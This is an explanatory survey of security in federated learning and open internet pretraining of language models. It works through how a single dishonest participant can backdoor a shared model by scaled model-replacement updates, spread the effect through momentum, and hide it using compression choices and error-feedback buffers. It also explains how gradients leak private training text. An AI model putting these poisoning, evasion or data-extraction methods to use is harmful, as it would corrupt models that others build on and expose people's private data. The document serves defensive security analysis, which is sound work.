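# Federated learning security research and the training of language models over the open internet

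## Federated learning and open pretraining: who is trusted with what

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and will not share. A server sends the current model to the parties, each party trains it on its own data, and the server averages the results. The name dates from 2016. Google soon used the method for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple used it for its QuickType keyboard and for recognising "Hey Siri". Since about 2017, security researchers have studied cheating participants, updates that leak private data, and false claims of completed work.

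An open pretraining run trains a language model from scratch over the internet, on machines the organiser does not own. Like federated learning, it sends out a model, collects results from many participants and averages them, so people who have to secure or audit such a run will naturally turn to the federated learning literature. But federated learning exists mainly to protect privacy, so the data has to stay where it is. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes decentralised language-model training as driven by resources, because no participant has enough chips in one place. The data in open pretraining is public, so the concern is whether the people supplying the computers can be trusted.

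The term "federated learning" has no settled meaning. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) treats federated learning as one way to pretrain models on small devices, and a group of institutions could pretrain a model on private text. Here the term means training in which participants keep their data to themselves.

### A round of federated learning

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical training round into five steps. The server picks some eligible participants, which for phones usually means devices that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Those participants download the current weights (the model's adjustable numbers) and a training program. Each one runs the program on its local data to compute an update. The server collects and combines the updates, leaving out stragglers once enough devices have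 reported. It then applies the combined update to the shared model.

In federated learning, participants send model updates to a server but keep their raw data. An update may still reveal something about that data, which is a privacy risk for the participant. Updates are also a risk to the server, because a dishonest participant may put anything it chooses in them.

Cross-device federated learning, one of the method's two forms, runs on phones and similar devices. Avent and colleagues give rough figures of a million to ten billion devices in the population, 50 to 5,000 devices in each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds. A given device will probably take part only once, and the server cannot address a specific device. At least 5% of the devices that start a round fail to finish it.

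Cross-silo federated learning joins a few organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that want a model trained on their combined records but cannot share those records. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, say there are usually no more than a hundred participants; *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives a range from two to hundreds. The participants are identified, stay online and mostly take part in every round. This makes a hostile hospital a different security problem from a hostile phone, since it can interfere in every round and the phone may get only one chance. Huang and colleagues also note that existing studies had mainly dealt with phones.

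### Why pretraining normally needs one data centre

Pretraining is the long first stage of making a language model. The model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. This is a fairly ordinary optimisation problem, made difficult by its size.

Data parallelism is the simplest way to share the work. Every machine holds a full copy of the model, processes its own slice of the text, and computes a gradient, which has one number for each weight in the model, showing how that weight should change. The machines must then average their gradients before any of them can take the next step. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the hardware that this method assumes, with hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in one server, tens between servers, and delays of a few microseconds. Internet links offer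 hundreds of megabits per second, with delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates the communication time needed to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over a home internet connection. With an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange of uncompressed gradients takes about eight days, so the roughly 235,000 exchanges needed for training would take about 5,000 years.

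The other obstacle is that the machines must work in lockstep. No step is complete until the slowest machine has finished, so one failed chip stalls all the rest. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 chips and, as Avraham and colleagues recount, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A company can cope with that if it owns the building, keeps spare machines and restarts from the last saved copy. Coping is much harder when the machines belong to strangers who may switch them off at any moment.

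Engineers eased the bandwidth problem largely by having the machines communicate less often. In DiLoCo, an algorithm from Google DeepMind, each participant takes many training steps alone before it sends anything. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers went up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality. After its local steps, each participant sends a pseudo-gradient, the difference between the shared weights and its own. Subtracting the plain average of these differences from the shared weights gives the average of the participants' models, which is very nearly what a federated server computes.

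Compression also greatly reduces the data participants must send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model whose participants shrank their pseudo-gradients more than 146-fold. The participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds communicating, with upload speeds of no more than 110 megabits per second. Avraham and colleagues' Agora system instead splits the model into successive groups of layers. Each participant holds one group and passes compressed intermediate results along.

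Epoch AI estimates from the DiLoCo experiments that going from one participant to eight reduces model quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5.

### How large the internet runs are

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated the largest internet pretraining runs at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations that make up training). These runs were INTELLECT-1 from Prime Intellect, Consilience 40B from Nous Research and an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis Research. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run anywhere, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much as the largest internet runs.

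Training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that they would hold. It found the technical obstacles surmountable but thought such projects were unlikely to gather enough machines this decade. The largest active network it found had about one three-hundredth of the throughput of a frontier data centre.

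Several runs have appeared since, and their parameter counts are a poor guide to how much computation went into training them. A common rule of thumb estimates this at six operations per parameter per token of text. By that rule, Covenant-72B, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues trained on Agora, took about 2.6 × 10²². It has 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, with 330 contributed machines coming and going. Orion-100B has the most parameters of the three but had by far the least training. Cruz presents it in *Orion-100B* as a test of whether the system works at all. The run used 48 GPUs (the chips used for training) for about two days and processed 1.1 billion tokens, which took less than 10²¹ FLOP.

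Covenant-72B used about eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, whose technical report came out some fifteen months earlier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but that is closer to fivefold growth a year than to twentyfold. Frontier training runs have grown as well. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing The New York Times, reports that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations, about two thousand times as many as Covenant-72B. The two counts come from different sources, so the ratio is rough, but it gives no sign that the gap has narrowed since Epoch AI measured it.

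Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a conventional data centre. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model one would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

For security, the admission rule matters at least as much as the size. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience were whitelisted, so only approved participants could join. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were permissionless and accepted anyone whose hardware met the requirements. Covenant-72B expected each participant to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour according to Cruz, who is building a rival system. Pluralis-8B ran mostly on consumer graphics cards.

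### What an attacker can do

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples that a participant trains on, but the training computation still runs as specified. The attacker might swap the labels on a set of photographs or add doctored documents to a text collection. In model poisoning, the attacker sends a manipulated update directly. Avent and colleagues point out that data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because poisoned data also produces an altered update. They suspected that model poisoning was provably stronger but knew of no formal statement of this.

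A Byzantine participant is one that may send anything, whether from malice or faulty hardware. The term comes from distributed computing and describes the worst case. A defence that holds against Byzantine participants makes no assumptions about their goals or abilities.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars so that the model learns to call them birds. The trained model then labels any marked green car as a bird but handles other pictures normally. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so an accuracy test may well miss the backdoor.

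Free riders collect the model or a payment without doing the assigned training. They only want the reward and aren't trying to manipulate the model.

### The two settings compared

The table gives typical conditions. "Coordinator" means whoever collects and combines the updates. Secure aggregation (fifth row) is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

| | Federated learning | Open pretraining run |
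|---|---|---|
| Whose data is it, and is it secret? | Each participant's own, and secret | Public web text, not secret |
| Who assigns the data? | Nobody; participants train on what they already have | The organiser, who divides a corpus into shards |
| How alike is the participants' data? | Often very different, in content and in amount | Similar, provided the organiser shuffles the corpus before dividing it |
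| How many participants contribute per round? | 50–5,000 phones, or 2–100 institutions | Up to 14 in INTELLECT-1; at most 20 in Covenant-72B, 16.9 on average |
| Can the coordinator inspect a single update? | Only without secure aggregation | Yes; in Covenant-72B other participants can download it too |
| Can the coordinator redo the work? | No, because it lacks the data | In principle, since it has the data and the starting weights, but a full repeat costs as much as the original |
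| What does an attacker gain? | A damaged or backdoored model; other participants' private data | A damaged or backdoored model; rewards for work not done; in some designs, a share of ownership |
| Who receives the final weights? | The operator, who decides where to deploy them; participants see interim versions | Usually everyone, through open release; in Agora, no single participant holds them all |

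The row on similarity matters for interpreting unusual updates. People type different things into their phones, and hospitals see different patients, so an honest participant's update can be far from the average. When participants train on random shards of the same corpus, differences in their data are less likely to explain such an update.

The entries in the row on redoing the work depend on who holds the data. Some defences against model poisoning give the same computation to several machines and compare the answers. Avent and colleagues observe that these defences generally assume a server that can read the data, or at least shuffle it among participants. A federated server can do neither, while the organiser of an open run can do both. The organiser may still lack the computing power to check much of the work, since it set up the run to use computers it did not have.

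Paying contributors changes attackers' motives. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes giving contributors part-ownership of the model in proportion to the computation they supply. Long acknowledges that this creates a clear incentive to fake the computation and still claim a share. Long also lists sabotage and altered model behaviour as continuing threats, and adds attempts to take control of the network and theft of the credentials that prove ownership.

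The last row covers two quite different plans. Lidin and colleagues published the weights of Covenant-72B, including intermediate versions, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. A backdoor in a keyboard model reaches the users of that keyboard, but one in openly released weights could reach anyone who builds on them, including people who don't know how the model was trained. Long instead wants a model that nobody can extract from the network, because contributors' shares would lose their value if someone could run a copy more cheaply elsewhere. Agora partly achieves this by giving each participant only some of the layers. No central machine drives its training, but Pluralis still runs the service that decides who may join.

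## What one participant can do through a local-update step

In most open runs, a participant trains alone for a while and can then send any numbers as its update. The fraction of that update that reaches the shared model depends on a few settings that differ between runs, and it can be calculated by hand.

### Federated averaging and DiLoCo

The original algorithm, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Participant i starts from the shared weights w, runs ordinary gradient descent on its own data, usually for several passes, and returns its new weights wᵢ. In the server's average, each participant counts in proportion to its number of training examples nᵢ, with n as the total:

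new w = Σ (nᵢ / n) wᵢ

If each participant took one step on all of its data, averaging the resulting models would be the same as averaging gradients. Averaging after many steps is riskier, because the average of two good neural networks can be a very bad one. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. When the two networks started from different random weights, their average performed badly. When they started from the same weights, their average did better on the full training set than either network alone. Every round therefore begins by giving all participants the same model.

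DiLoCo keeps this scheme but changes the optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes of the weights. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, themselves describe it as a variant of federated averaging. The inner steps use AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which sets a separate step size for each weight from running averages of past gradients. Each participant then sends its pseudo-gradient Δᵢ = w − wᵢ, and the run averages these over the R participants:

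Δ = (1/R) Σ (w − wᵢ)

The outer step treats Δ as if it were a gradient. Simply subtracting it would be federated averaging with equal shares. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum instead. It keeps a decaying sum v of past averages and lets that sum push the weights as well:

new v = μv + Δ

new w = w − α(Δ + μ × new v)

Here α is the outer learning rate and μ is the momentum. Douillard and colleagues tried several outer optimisers on models of up to 400 million parameters. Plain subtraction did poorly, and they settled on α = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. Covenant-72B has 180 times as many parameters as their largest model, but its training used plain subtraction.

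| | Federated averaging | DiLoCo | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner optimiser | Gradient descent | AdamW | AdamW |
| Local work per round | One or more passes over local data | 500 steps by default | 30 steps |
| Weight of each participant | In proportion to its data | Equal, if shards are random | Equal, after adjusting for size |
| Outer step | Take the average | Nesterov momentum, α = 0.7, μ = 0.9 | Subtract the average, α = 1, later 0.65 |

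### What the coordinator cannot see

The coordinator of an open run knows which shard it assigned, but it receives only Δᵢ and must trust that the participant trained as instructed. The update does not record which text the participant used, how many inner steps they took, what learning rate they used, or whether they trained at all.

The optimiser state is hidden too. AdamW stores two running averages for every weight and uses them in every step. Douillard and colleagues considered synchronising them between participants, but this tripled the traffic without improving the model much, so each participant keeps its own. A checker with the right data and starting weights therefore can't reproduce an honest update exactly without the participant's optimiser state from the start of the round. The checker must either trust that copy or find a way to verify it.

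*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) assumes an attacker who controls one participant's local data, its training procedure and settings, and the weights it submits. The attacker can also change tactics from one round to the next, but cannot change the averaging rule or what honest participants do. The paper had training on phones in mind, but its assumptions apply almost unchanged to an open run. The organiser of an open run chooses the training data, but a dishonest participant can ignore that choice.

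Participants trained privately for longer between merges in INTELLECT-1 than in Covenant-72B. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes rounds of 100 inner steps, which took about 38 minutes. A Covenant-72B round had 30 steps and lasted 20 minutes, during which each participant was supposed to train on about 11.8 million tokens. The published step and token counts imply that INTELLECT-1 merged its updates roughly 930 times over the run and Covenant-72B roughly 5,500 times.

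In Douillard and colleagues' tests, going from 50 to 1,000 inner steps raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. Longer stretches of local training harm security mainly because anyone checking the work has more of it to repeat. An attacker who only wants to send false numbers doesn't need a 38-minute stretch to do so.

INTELLECT-1 is also an exception to the rule that the organiser of an open run can inspect each update. It merged pseudo-gradients by passing running totals around a ring of participants, each adding its own numbers to the total its neighbour sent. Most messages therefore combine several updates, and nobody can inspect a single update unless the participants also store it separately. A dishonest participant in such a ring could alter the running total as well as its own contribution. This has the same effect on the final sum as sending a different update,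 but it is harder to trace. Whitelisting made this less of a worry than it would be in a permissionless run.

### How far one update can move the model

Suppose that R participants contribute to a round with plain averaging at outer rate α. One of them sends an arbitrary pseudo-gradient d and the others send honest ones. The new weights are:

new w = w − (α/R)(d + sum of the honest Δᵢ)

The dishonest participant has moved the weights by αd/R, and nothing in the formula limits d. If the attacker wants the shared model to become some model X, it can solve for the d that does this:

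d = (R/α)(w − X) − sum of the honest Δᵢ

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. They leave out the last term because the honest changes roughly cancel once a model has nearly converged. The attacker then trains the model they want, subtracts the shared model from it, and multiplies the difference by R/α. With 20 participants and a rate of 1, the factor is 20. In their experiments on image classification and next-word prediction, the factor was 100. One attacked round was enough to plant hidden behaviour in the shared model. A factor below R/α replaces the model only partly, but can still be enough to plant the behaviour. An attacker who doesn't know R or α can raise the factor a little each round and watch the result, though both numbers are often public in an open run.

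In the middle of pretraining, the honest updates do not cancel out, because the model is still learning from them. This hardly matters to the attacker, who can ignore them and still get X plus one round of honest progress. In Covenant-72B, the attacker might even be able to subtract them exactly, because participants can download one another's pseudo-gradients. An attacker who uploaded late enough could add up the others' pseudo-gradients first, but would have to guess which ones the run would select.

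When updates are weighted by the amount of training data behind them, as in federated averaging, *Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives the scaling factor as the total number of training examples in the round divided by the attacker's own number. A participant who can overstate how much data it has therefore needs less scaling. Open runs that weight all participants equally don't have this problem.

A scaled-up update may stand out in an open run, because the participants' data usually lacks the variety that Bagdasaryan and colleagues relied on to hide such an update. Douillard and colleagues found that pseudo-gradients were much more alike when participants trained on random shards than when each had its own kind of text.

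AdamW also makes the size of an honest update fairly predictable, because each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. A weight can move by about 0.0036 over 30 steps at Covenant-72B's peak rate of 0.00012, and by about 0.0075 over 100 steps at INTELLECT-1's rate of 0.000075. A change many times larger did not come from the prescribed training. An attacker who knows that the run rejects updates above a certain size will scale an update up to that limit, then try again in later rounds. Covenant-72B rescales pseudo-gradients relative to their median size so that an oversized one cannot dominate.

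One attacker among 20 participants can have more than a twentieth of the influence on the average, even with an update of normal size. Suppose all 20 pseudo-gradients have the same length. If the 19 honest ones point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their sum is only √19, or about 4.4, times as long as one of them. The attacker's update is then 23% as long as that sum. If the honest ones all point the same way, the figure is about 5%. Douillard and colleagues saw this cancelling when the shards differed in content, and the length of the average fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of participants. Shuffling the corpus before dividing it should therefore weaken an attacker as well as make odd updates easier to spot.

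### Momentum carries an update into later rounds

With plain averaging over 20 participants and a learning rate of 1, one injected pseudo-gradient d moves the weights by d/20, only in the round it is submitted. With momentum, d/20 also enters the running sum v, so it continues to affect the weights in later rounds, even after the attacker has left.

With DiLoCo's settings, the first round moves the weights by 0.7 × (1 + 0.9) = 1.33 times d/20. The next round adds 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.567 times d/20, and each later round adds nine-tenths as much as the one before. The total is 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7 times d/20, or 0.35d, if the other participants do not correct it.

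| Rounds, counting the attacked one | Total movement with α = 0.7, μ = 0.9 | Total movement with α = 1, no momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067d | 0.05d |
| 5 | 0.164d | 0.05d |
| 10 | 0.240d | 0.05d |
| 20 | 0.312d | 0.05d |
| No limit | 0.350d | 0.05d |

Momentum multiplies the honest participants' steady contributions by seven, just as it does the attacker's, so an attacker's share of the total is still one in 20. But momentum delays most of the effect, and 81% of the movement is still to come after the attacked round. An organiser who spots the bad update at that point and bans the sender stops very little of it. The organiser also has to reverse the step already taken and subtract d/20 from v, or go back to a checkpoint that includes the old v. In INTELLECT-1 every node kept its own copy of the outer optimiser's state, so all the copies would need the same correction.

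An attacker also needs a smaller scaling factor to eventually shift the weights by w − X. The factor is 20/7, or about 2.9, compared with 20 under plain averaging. The smaller enlargement is easier to hide, but the attacker gives up some control because the shift arrives over dozens of rounds while everyone else continues to train.

In the next round, honest participants start from the displaced weights, and their training corrects the displacement wherever it makes the model worse at predicting their text. This would strongly counteract crude sabotage, but it would do very little against a change that affects only a rare phrase, since hardly anyone's shard contains that phrase.

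### What compression changes

Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, a compressed relative of DiLoCo. In the steps Lidin and colleagues describe, a participant adds to its pseudo-gradient a buffer of leftovers from earlier rounds, multiplied by 0.95. It divides the result into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps only the 64 largest in each block, which is called top-k selection. It rounds each of these to one of four values (quantisation) and sends them with their positions. Everything it did not send goes back into the buffer, which is called error feedback. Each value takes two bits and each position takes 12, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, which gives the 146-fold compression.

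Top-k selection lets a participant change at most one weight in 64 per round, so changing all of them would take at least 64 rounds, or nearly 23 hours at Covenant-72B's pace. But the participant picks the positions, and nothing in the message proves that they held the 64 largest values. Similarly, Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that when a federated system asks participants to blank out random parts of an update, an attacker can skip the blanking or blank out only the parts it doesn't need.

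An attacker benefits from choosing which positions to send, because SparseLoCo's average divides by the number of participants even at positions where only one of them sent a value. If all 20 participants chose at random, each position in the attacker's message would have a 74% chance of having no other sender. Honest participants don't choose at random, and an attacker can study which positions they tend to leave out and send changes there, where no other participant's changes counteract them, at least for that round.

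Quantisation may not limit the size of an update. Even if only four values are permitted, a sender who sets their scale can enlarge all four together. INTELLECT-1's eight-bit scheme computed a mean and a standard deviation for each block of weights and cut off anything more than six standard deviations from the mean. This trims an isolated spike, but an attacker who multiplies the whole block by 20 also multiplies the standard deviation by 20, so nothing gets trimmed.

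Error feedback helps an attacker hide. The buffer stays on the participant's machine, and an honest message depends on what has built up there over many rounds. A number that keeps falling just short of the top 64 can grow towards 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times its change in one round before the participant sends it. An honest participant may therefore send an unusually large entry, so the ceiling of 0.0036 worked out above cannot serve as a test for single entries in Covenant-72B. An attacker among 20 participants happens to need the same factor of 20. Anyone repeating a participant's round would need this buffer as well as the optimiser state.

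Consilience used DeMo (decoupled momentum optimisation). Lidin and colleagues class it as a single-step method, meaning that participants communicate after every training step, so each trains privately for only one step at a time. Each participant still keeps its own momentum and sends only the strongest components. The part it holds back works much like SparseLoCo's buffer, and the coordinator can't see either one.

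If each of 20 participants can send only +1 or −1 for each weight, a dishonest one can change the average by at most 2/20 and can't scale up its update to gain more influence. It can have a larger effect on some weights if the run then takes the sign of the total, as in a vote. Where the other 19 split ten to nine, the attacker decides whether the weight moves a full step or not at all, but it can't change the result where they mostly agree. Close splits are most likely at weights that matter little for ordinary text, which are also good places to hide malicious changes.

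An uncompressed pseudo-gradient may contain a fair number of entries that training barely needs. Douillard and colleagues used a sign-based rule to remove half of the entries from each pseudo-gradient, and perplexity rose by only 0.39%. A participant might therefore do most of its assigned work and use the spare entries for its own purposes.

### Research on DiLoCo itself

Little work published in 2025 or 2026 directly attacks or hardens DiLoCo pretraining. The closest attack is in *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which studied language models trained jointly at several distant sites. A single dishonest participant tried to undo the models' safety training so that they would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. To defend against this, the server discarded updates that lowered performance on ordinary tasks and tested uploaded models with malicious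 prompts. Across three widely used models, the attack succeeded 80% of the time, and the defences detected it 7% of the time.

Tang and colleagues list INTELLECT-1's training method among the settings they have in mind. But their attack undoes safety training, which a model in the middle of pretraining has not yet had. Their result is good evidence that one participant's update can survive averaging in a language model, but weaker evidence that a change planted early in pretraining would last through hundreds of billions of further tokens.

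Other recent work covers related kinds of training. *SENTINEL* (2026) studies runs in which each participant holds only some of the layers. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies participants who exchange adapters, small add-on modules for an existing model. In its tests, an undefended participant could end up obeying the attacker's trigger every time, while the proposed defence kept the rate to 10% or less for every honest participant. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) attacked reinforcement learning in which participants swap written answers, with success rates of up to 100% within 50 iterations. The arithmetic above doesn't apply to their attacks because there are no weight updates to scale.

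Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo's robustness to accidental failures, but not to false updates. They randomly dropped half of all pseudo-gradients, as an unreliable network might, and perplexity rose by only 2.1% even when the participants had different kinds of text. This result still suggests that a coordinator can discard many doubtful updates, including some honest ones, without making the model much worse.

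## Deciding whether updates should be hidden: gradient leakage and secure aggregation

A coordinator can discard a doubtful update only if it can see that update. Many federated learning systems hide individual updates with secure aggregation, which shows the server only their sum, because a single update can reveal the text or images used to compute it. The organiser of an open run has to decide early whether to hide updates, and the answer depends on how much they leak and whether the leak would harm anyone.

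### Recovering data from a gradient

In the smallest case, a single artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. The gradient for each weight is the input times an error signal, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal itself. If the inputs are 3 and 5 and the error signal is 2, the gradient is 6 and 10 for the weights and 2 for the bias. Anyone who sees those numbers can divide 6 and 10 by 2 to recover the inputs. If a second example with inputs 1 and 4 and an error signal of −1 is added, the summed gradient is 5 and 6 for the weights and 1 for the bias. Dividing then gives 5 and 6, which matches neither example.

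Real networks have many layers, so attackers usually search for the data instead. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, assume an attacker who knows the shared weights W and has received a gradient g from a participant. The attacker then goes through these steps:

1. Make up a random input x′ and label y′.
2. Compute the gradient g′ that they produce with the weights W.
3. Measure the squared distance between the two gradients, D = ‖g′ − g‖².
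4. Adjust x′ and y′, leaving W alone, so that D shrinks. Go back to step 2.

Once the gradients match closely, the made-up input usually resembles the real one. For text, the attacker searches over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, then picks the nearest real token to each. Zhu and colleagues recovered sentences from a conference website almost word for word after 30 rounds of searching. Their attack worked on batches of up to eight examples and images of up to 64 by 64 pixels. They used untrained networks and, for images, replaced some components with smoother ones. Geiping and colleagues extended the attack to standard, trained image networks in *Inverting Gradients* (2020). They compared the gradients' directions instead of the distance between them, and favoured smooth images.

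Most of this research assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but studies whatever it receives. A malicious server can extract more by altering the model it sends out, although participants who audit the model may notice, as Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues point out in *TIGER* (2026).

### Why gradients give away text

A language model has an embedding for every token in its vocabulary. In the simplest design, a batch of text produces gradients only for the embeddings of the tokens it contains. This part of the gradient therefore shows which words a participant used, but not their order.

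Early attacks on text had major difficulty recovering word order. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022), in *LAMP*, used a second language model, GPT-2, to score how natural each ordering was. Their attack alternates between a gradient search and random rearrangements of the words, keeping a rearrangement if it improves a combined score for gradient match and fluency. For the test sentence "i also believe that resident evil is not it", an earlier attack returned "resident . or. is pack down believe i evil", while LAMP returned "i also believe that resident resident resident evil not it".

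Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, found a way to test for exact tokens. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, each attention layer multiplies the token embeddings Z by several weight matrices. The gradient for one of these matrices is

gradient = Zᵀ × E

where E holds the error signals. Every column of this gradient is a mixture of the embeddings of the tokens in the batch. If the batch has b tokens and each embedding has d numbers, the mixtures fill only a b-dimensional slice of a d-dimensional space, provided that b is smaller than d. Two arrows drawn from the corner of a room, for example, define a flat plane, and a third arrow drawn at random will almost never lie in it. Similarly, the embedding of a token from the batch lies inside the slice, and the embedding of any other token almost certainly lies outside.

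The attacker can therefore test every token in the vocabulary, then use the next attention layer to work out the order of the tokens that pass. In a GPT-style model, the values at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so the attacker can extend a sentence one token at a time and keep the extensions that pass the same test.

Exact recovery becomes impossible when b exceeds d. Larger models tend to have wider embeddings, so they leak text from larger batches. GPT-2's embeddings have 768 numbers and LLaMA-2 7B's have 4,096.

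### Larger batches and more local steps

The table gives the share of words that each attack recovered, measured by an overlap score called ROUGE-1.

| Attack and model | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| LAMP on BERT | 1 short sentence: 90% | 4 short sentences: 66% |
| DAGER on GPT-2 | 32 sentences from film reviews: 98% | 64 sentences: 3% |
| DAGER on LLaMA-2 7B | 16 sentences from film reviews: 100% | 128 sentences: 99.7% |
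| SOMP on GPT-J-6B | 1 long film review: 99.5% | 8 long film reviews: 88% |
| TIGER on Gemma-3-4B | 1 passage of 16 tokens: 99% | 8 such passages, with added noise: 19% |

The two newest attacks in the table date from 2026. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) first assembles plausible sentences, then looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. On eight long reviews it recovered 88% of the words, compared with DAGER's 69%, and it still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128. TIGER, by Kalikman and colleagues, replaces DAGER's pass-or-fail test with a gradual search that moves candidate embeddings towards the slice, which makes it less sensitive to small errors. When Kalikman and colleagues rounded the gradients to 16 bits, TIGER's recovery from four passages fell from 99% to 95%, while DAGER's fell to zero. Petrov and colleagues had reported more than 99% for DAGER on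 16-bit versions of LLaMA-3, so the effect of rounding seems to depend on how it is done.

Several local steps between merges protect the data less than one might expect. The amount of different text behind an update seems to matter more than the number of steps. Balunović and colleagues attacked an update made from four steps, each on one sentence, and recovered about as much as from a single gradient on four sentences. Petrov and colleagues recovered 95% of the words after a participant made ten passes over 16 sentences, and 96% after 20 passes.

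In open pretraining, each update is computed from a large amount of varied text. A Covenant-72B participant processes 11.8 million tokens per round, roughly 1,400 times as many as DAGER's exact recovery would allow with embeddings of 8,192 numbers, the size used in the similarly large LLaMA-2-70B. AdamW's separate step sizes also disturb the mixtures that DAGER relies on, and compression then drops all but one value in 64. Zhu and colleagues found that setting more than about 20% of a gradient to zero stopped their attack.

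*FedSpy-LLM* (2026) lists small batches and full access to the model's parameters as the usual requirements for these attacks. In most designs for open runs, every participant has the parameters, so the main obstacle for an attacker is the need for small batches. This is a big obstacle, but organisers with private text should be careful about relying on it, because newer attacks have repeatedly worked where older ones failed. Some attacks combine leakage from several rounds, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026). That is a particular worry for a hospital that trains on the same records every round. It matters less in pretraining, where a participant usually moves on to new text.

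### Noise and differential privacy

Participants can also add random noise to an update before sending it. In Zhu and colleagues' image tests, noise strong enough to stop the attack lowered the model's accuracy from 76% to about 45%. Balunović and colleagues added noise that cut a BERT model's score on a grammar task from 0.557 to 0.364, and one version of their attack still recovered 70% of the words.

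Kalikman and colleagues' results are more encouraging for defenders. They found a level of noise that hardly affected Gemma-3-4B's accuracy in fine-tuning but cut TIGER's recovery rate for eight passages from 92% to 19%. The noise gave much less protection to a participant with a single passage, since TIGER still recovered 71% of the words.

Differential privacy replaces such tests with a guarantee. It limits how much one example, or one participant's whole dataset, can change the probability of any result of training:

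P(result with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

The same limit applies with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. In DP-SGD, the standard method, the trainer shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, adds noise in proportion to that maximum, and keeps a running total of the privacy lost. The noise tests above leave out the shortening and the running total, so they measure resistance to particular attacks but give no formal guarantee.

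A maximum length can also limit an attacker who scales up an update, if the server can enforce it. But the noise makes inspection harder. A coordinator may mistake a small malicious change for noise, and a checker cannot reproduce a noisy update without the random numbers used to generate the noise.

### Secure aggregation with three participants

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known secure aggregation protocol. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have the updates 5, 2 and 8, and the server should learn only their sum, 15. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 123 becomes 23 and −11 becomes 89.

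Each pair first agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server does not know. Ana and Ben agree on 37, Ana and Carla on 81, and Ben and Carla on 24. In each pair, the person whose name comes first in the alphabet adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

| | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | +37 +81 | 23 |
| Ben | 2 | −37 +24 | 89 |
| Carla | 8 | −81 −24 | 3 |
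| Total | 15 | 0 | 115, which wraps to 15 |

Every mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the masks cancel in the total. The server learns nothing from a single masked number, because it could stand for any update from 0 to 99. Real updates have millions of entries, and each pair uses a shared secret to generate a separate mask for every entry. Each pair agrees on its secret through a key exchange, which works even when the server carries all their messages.

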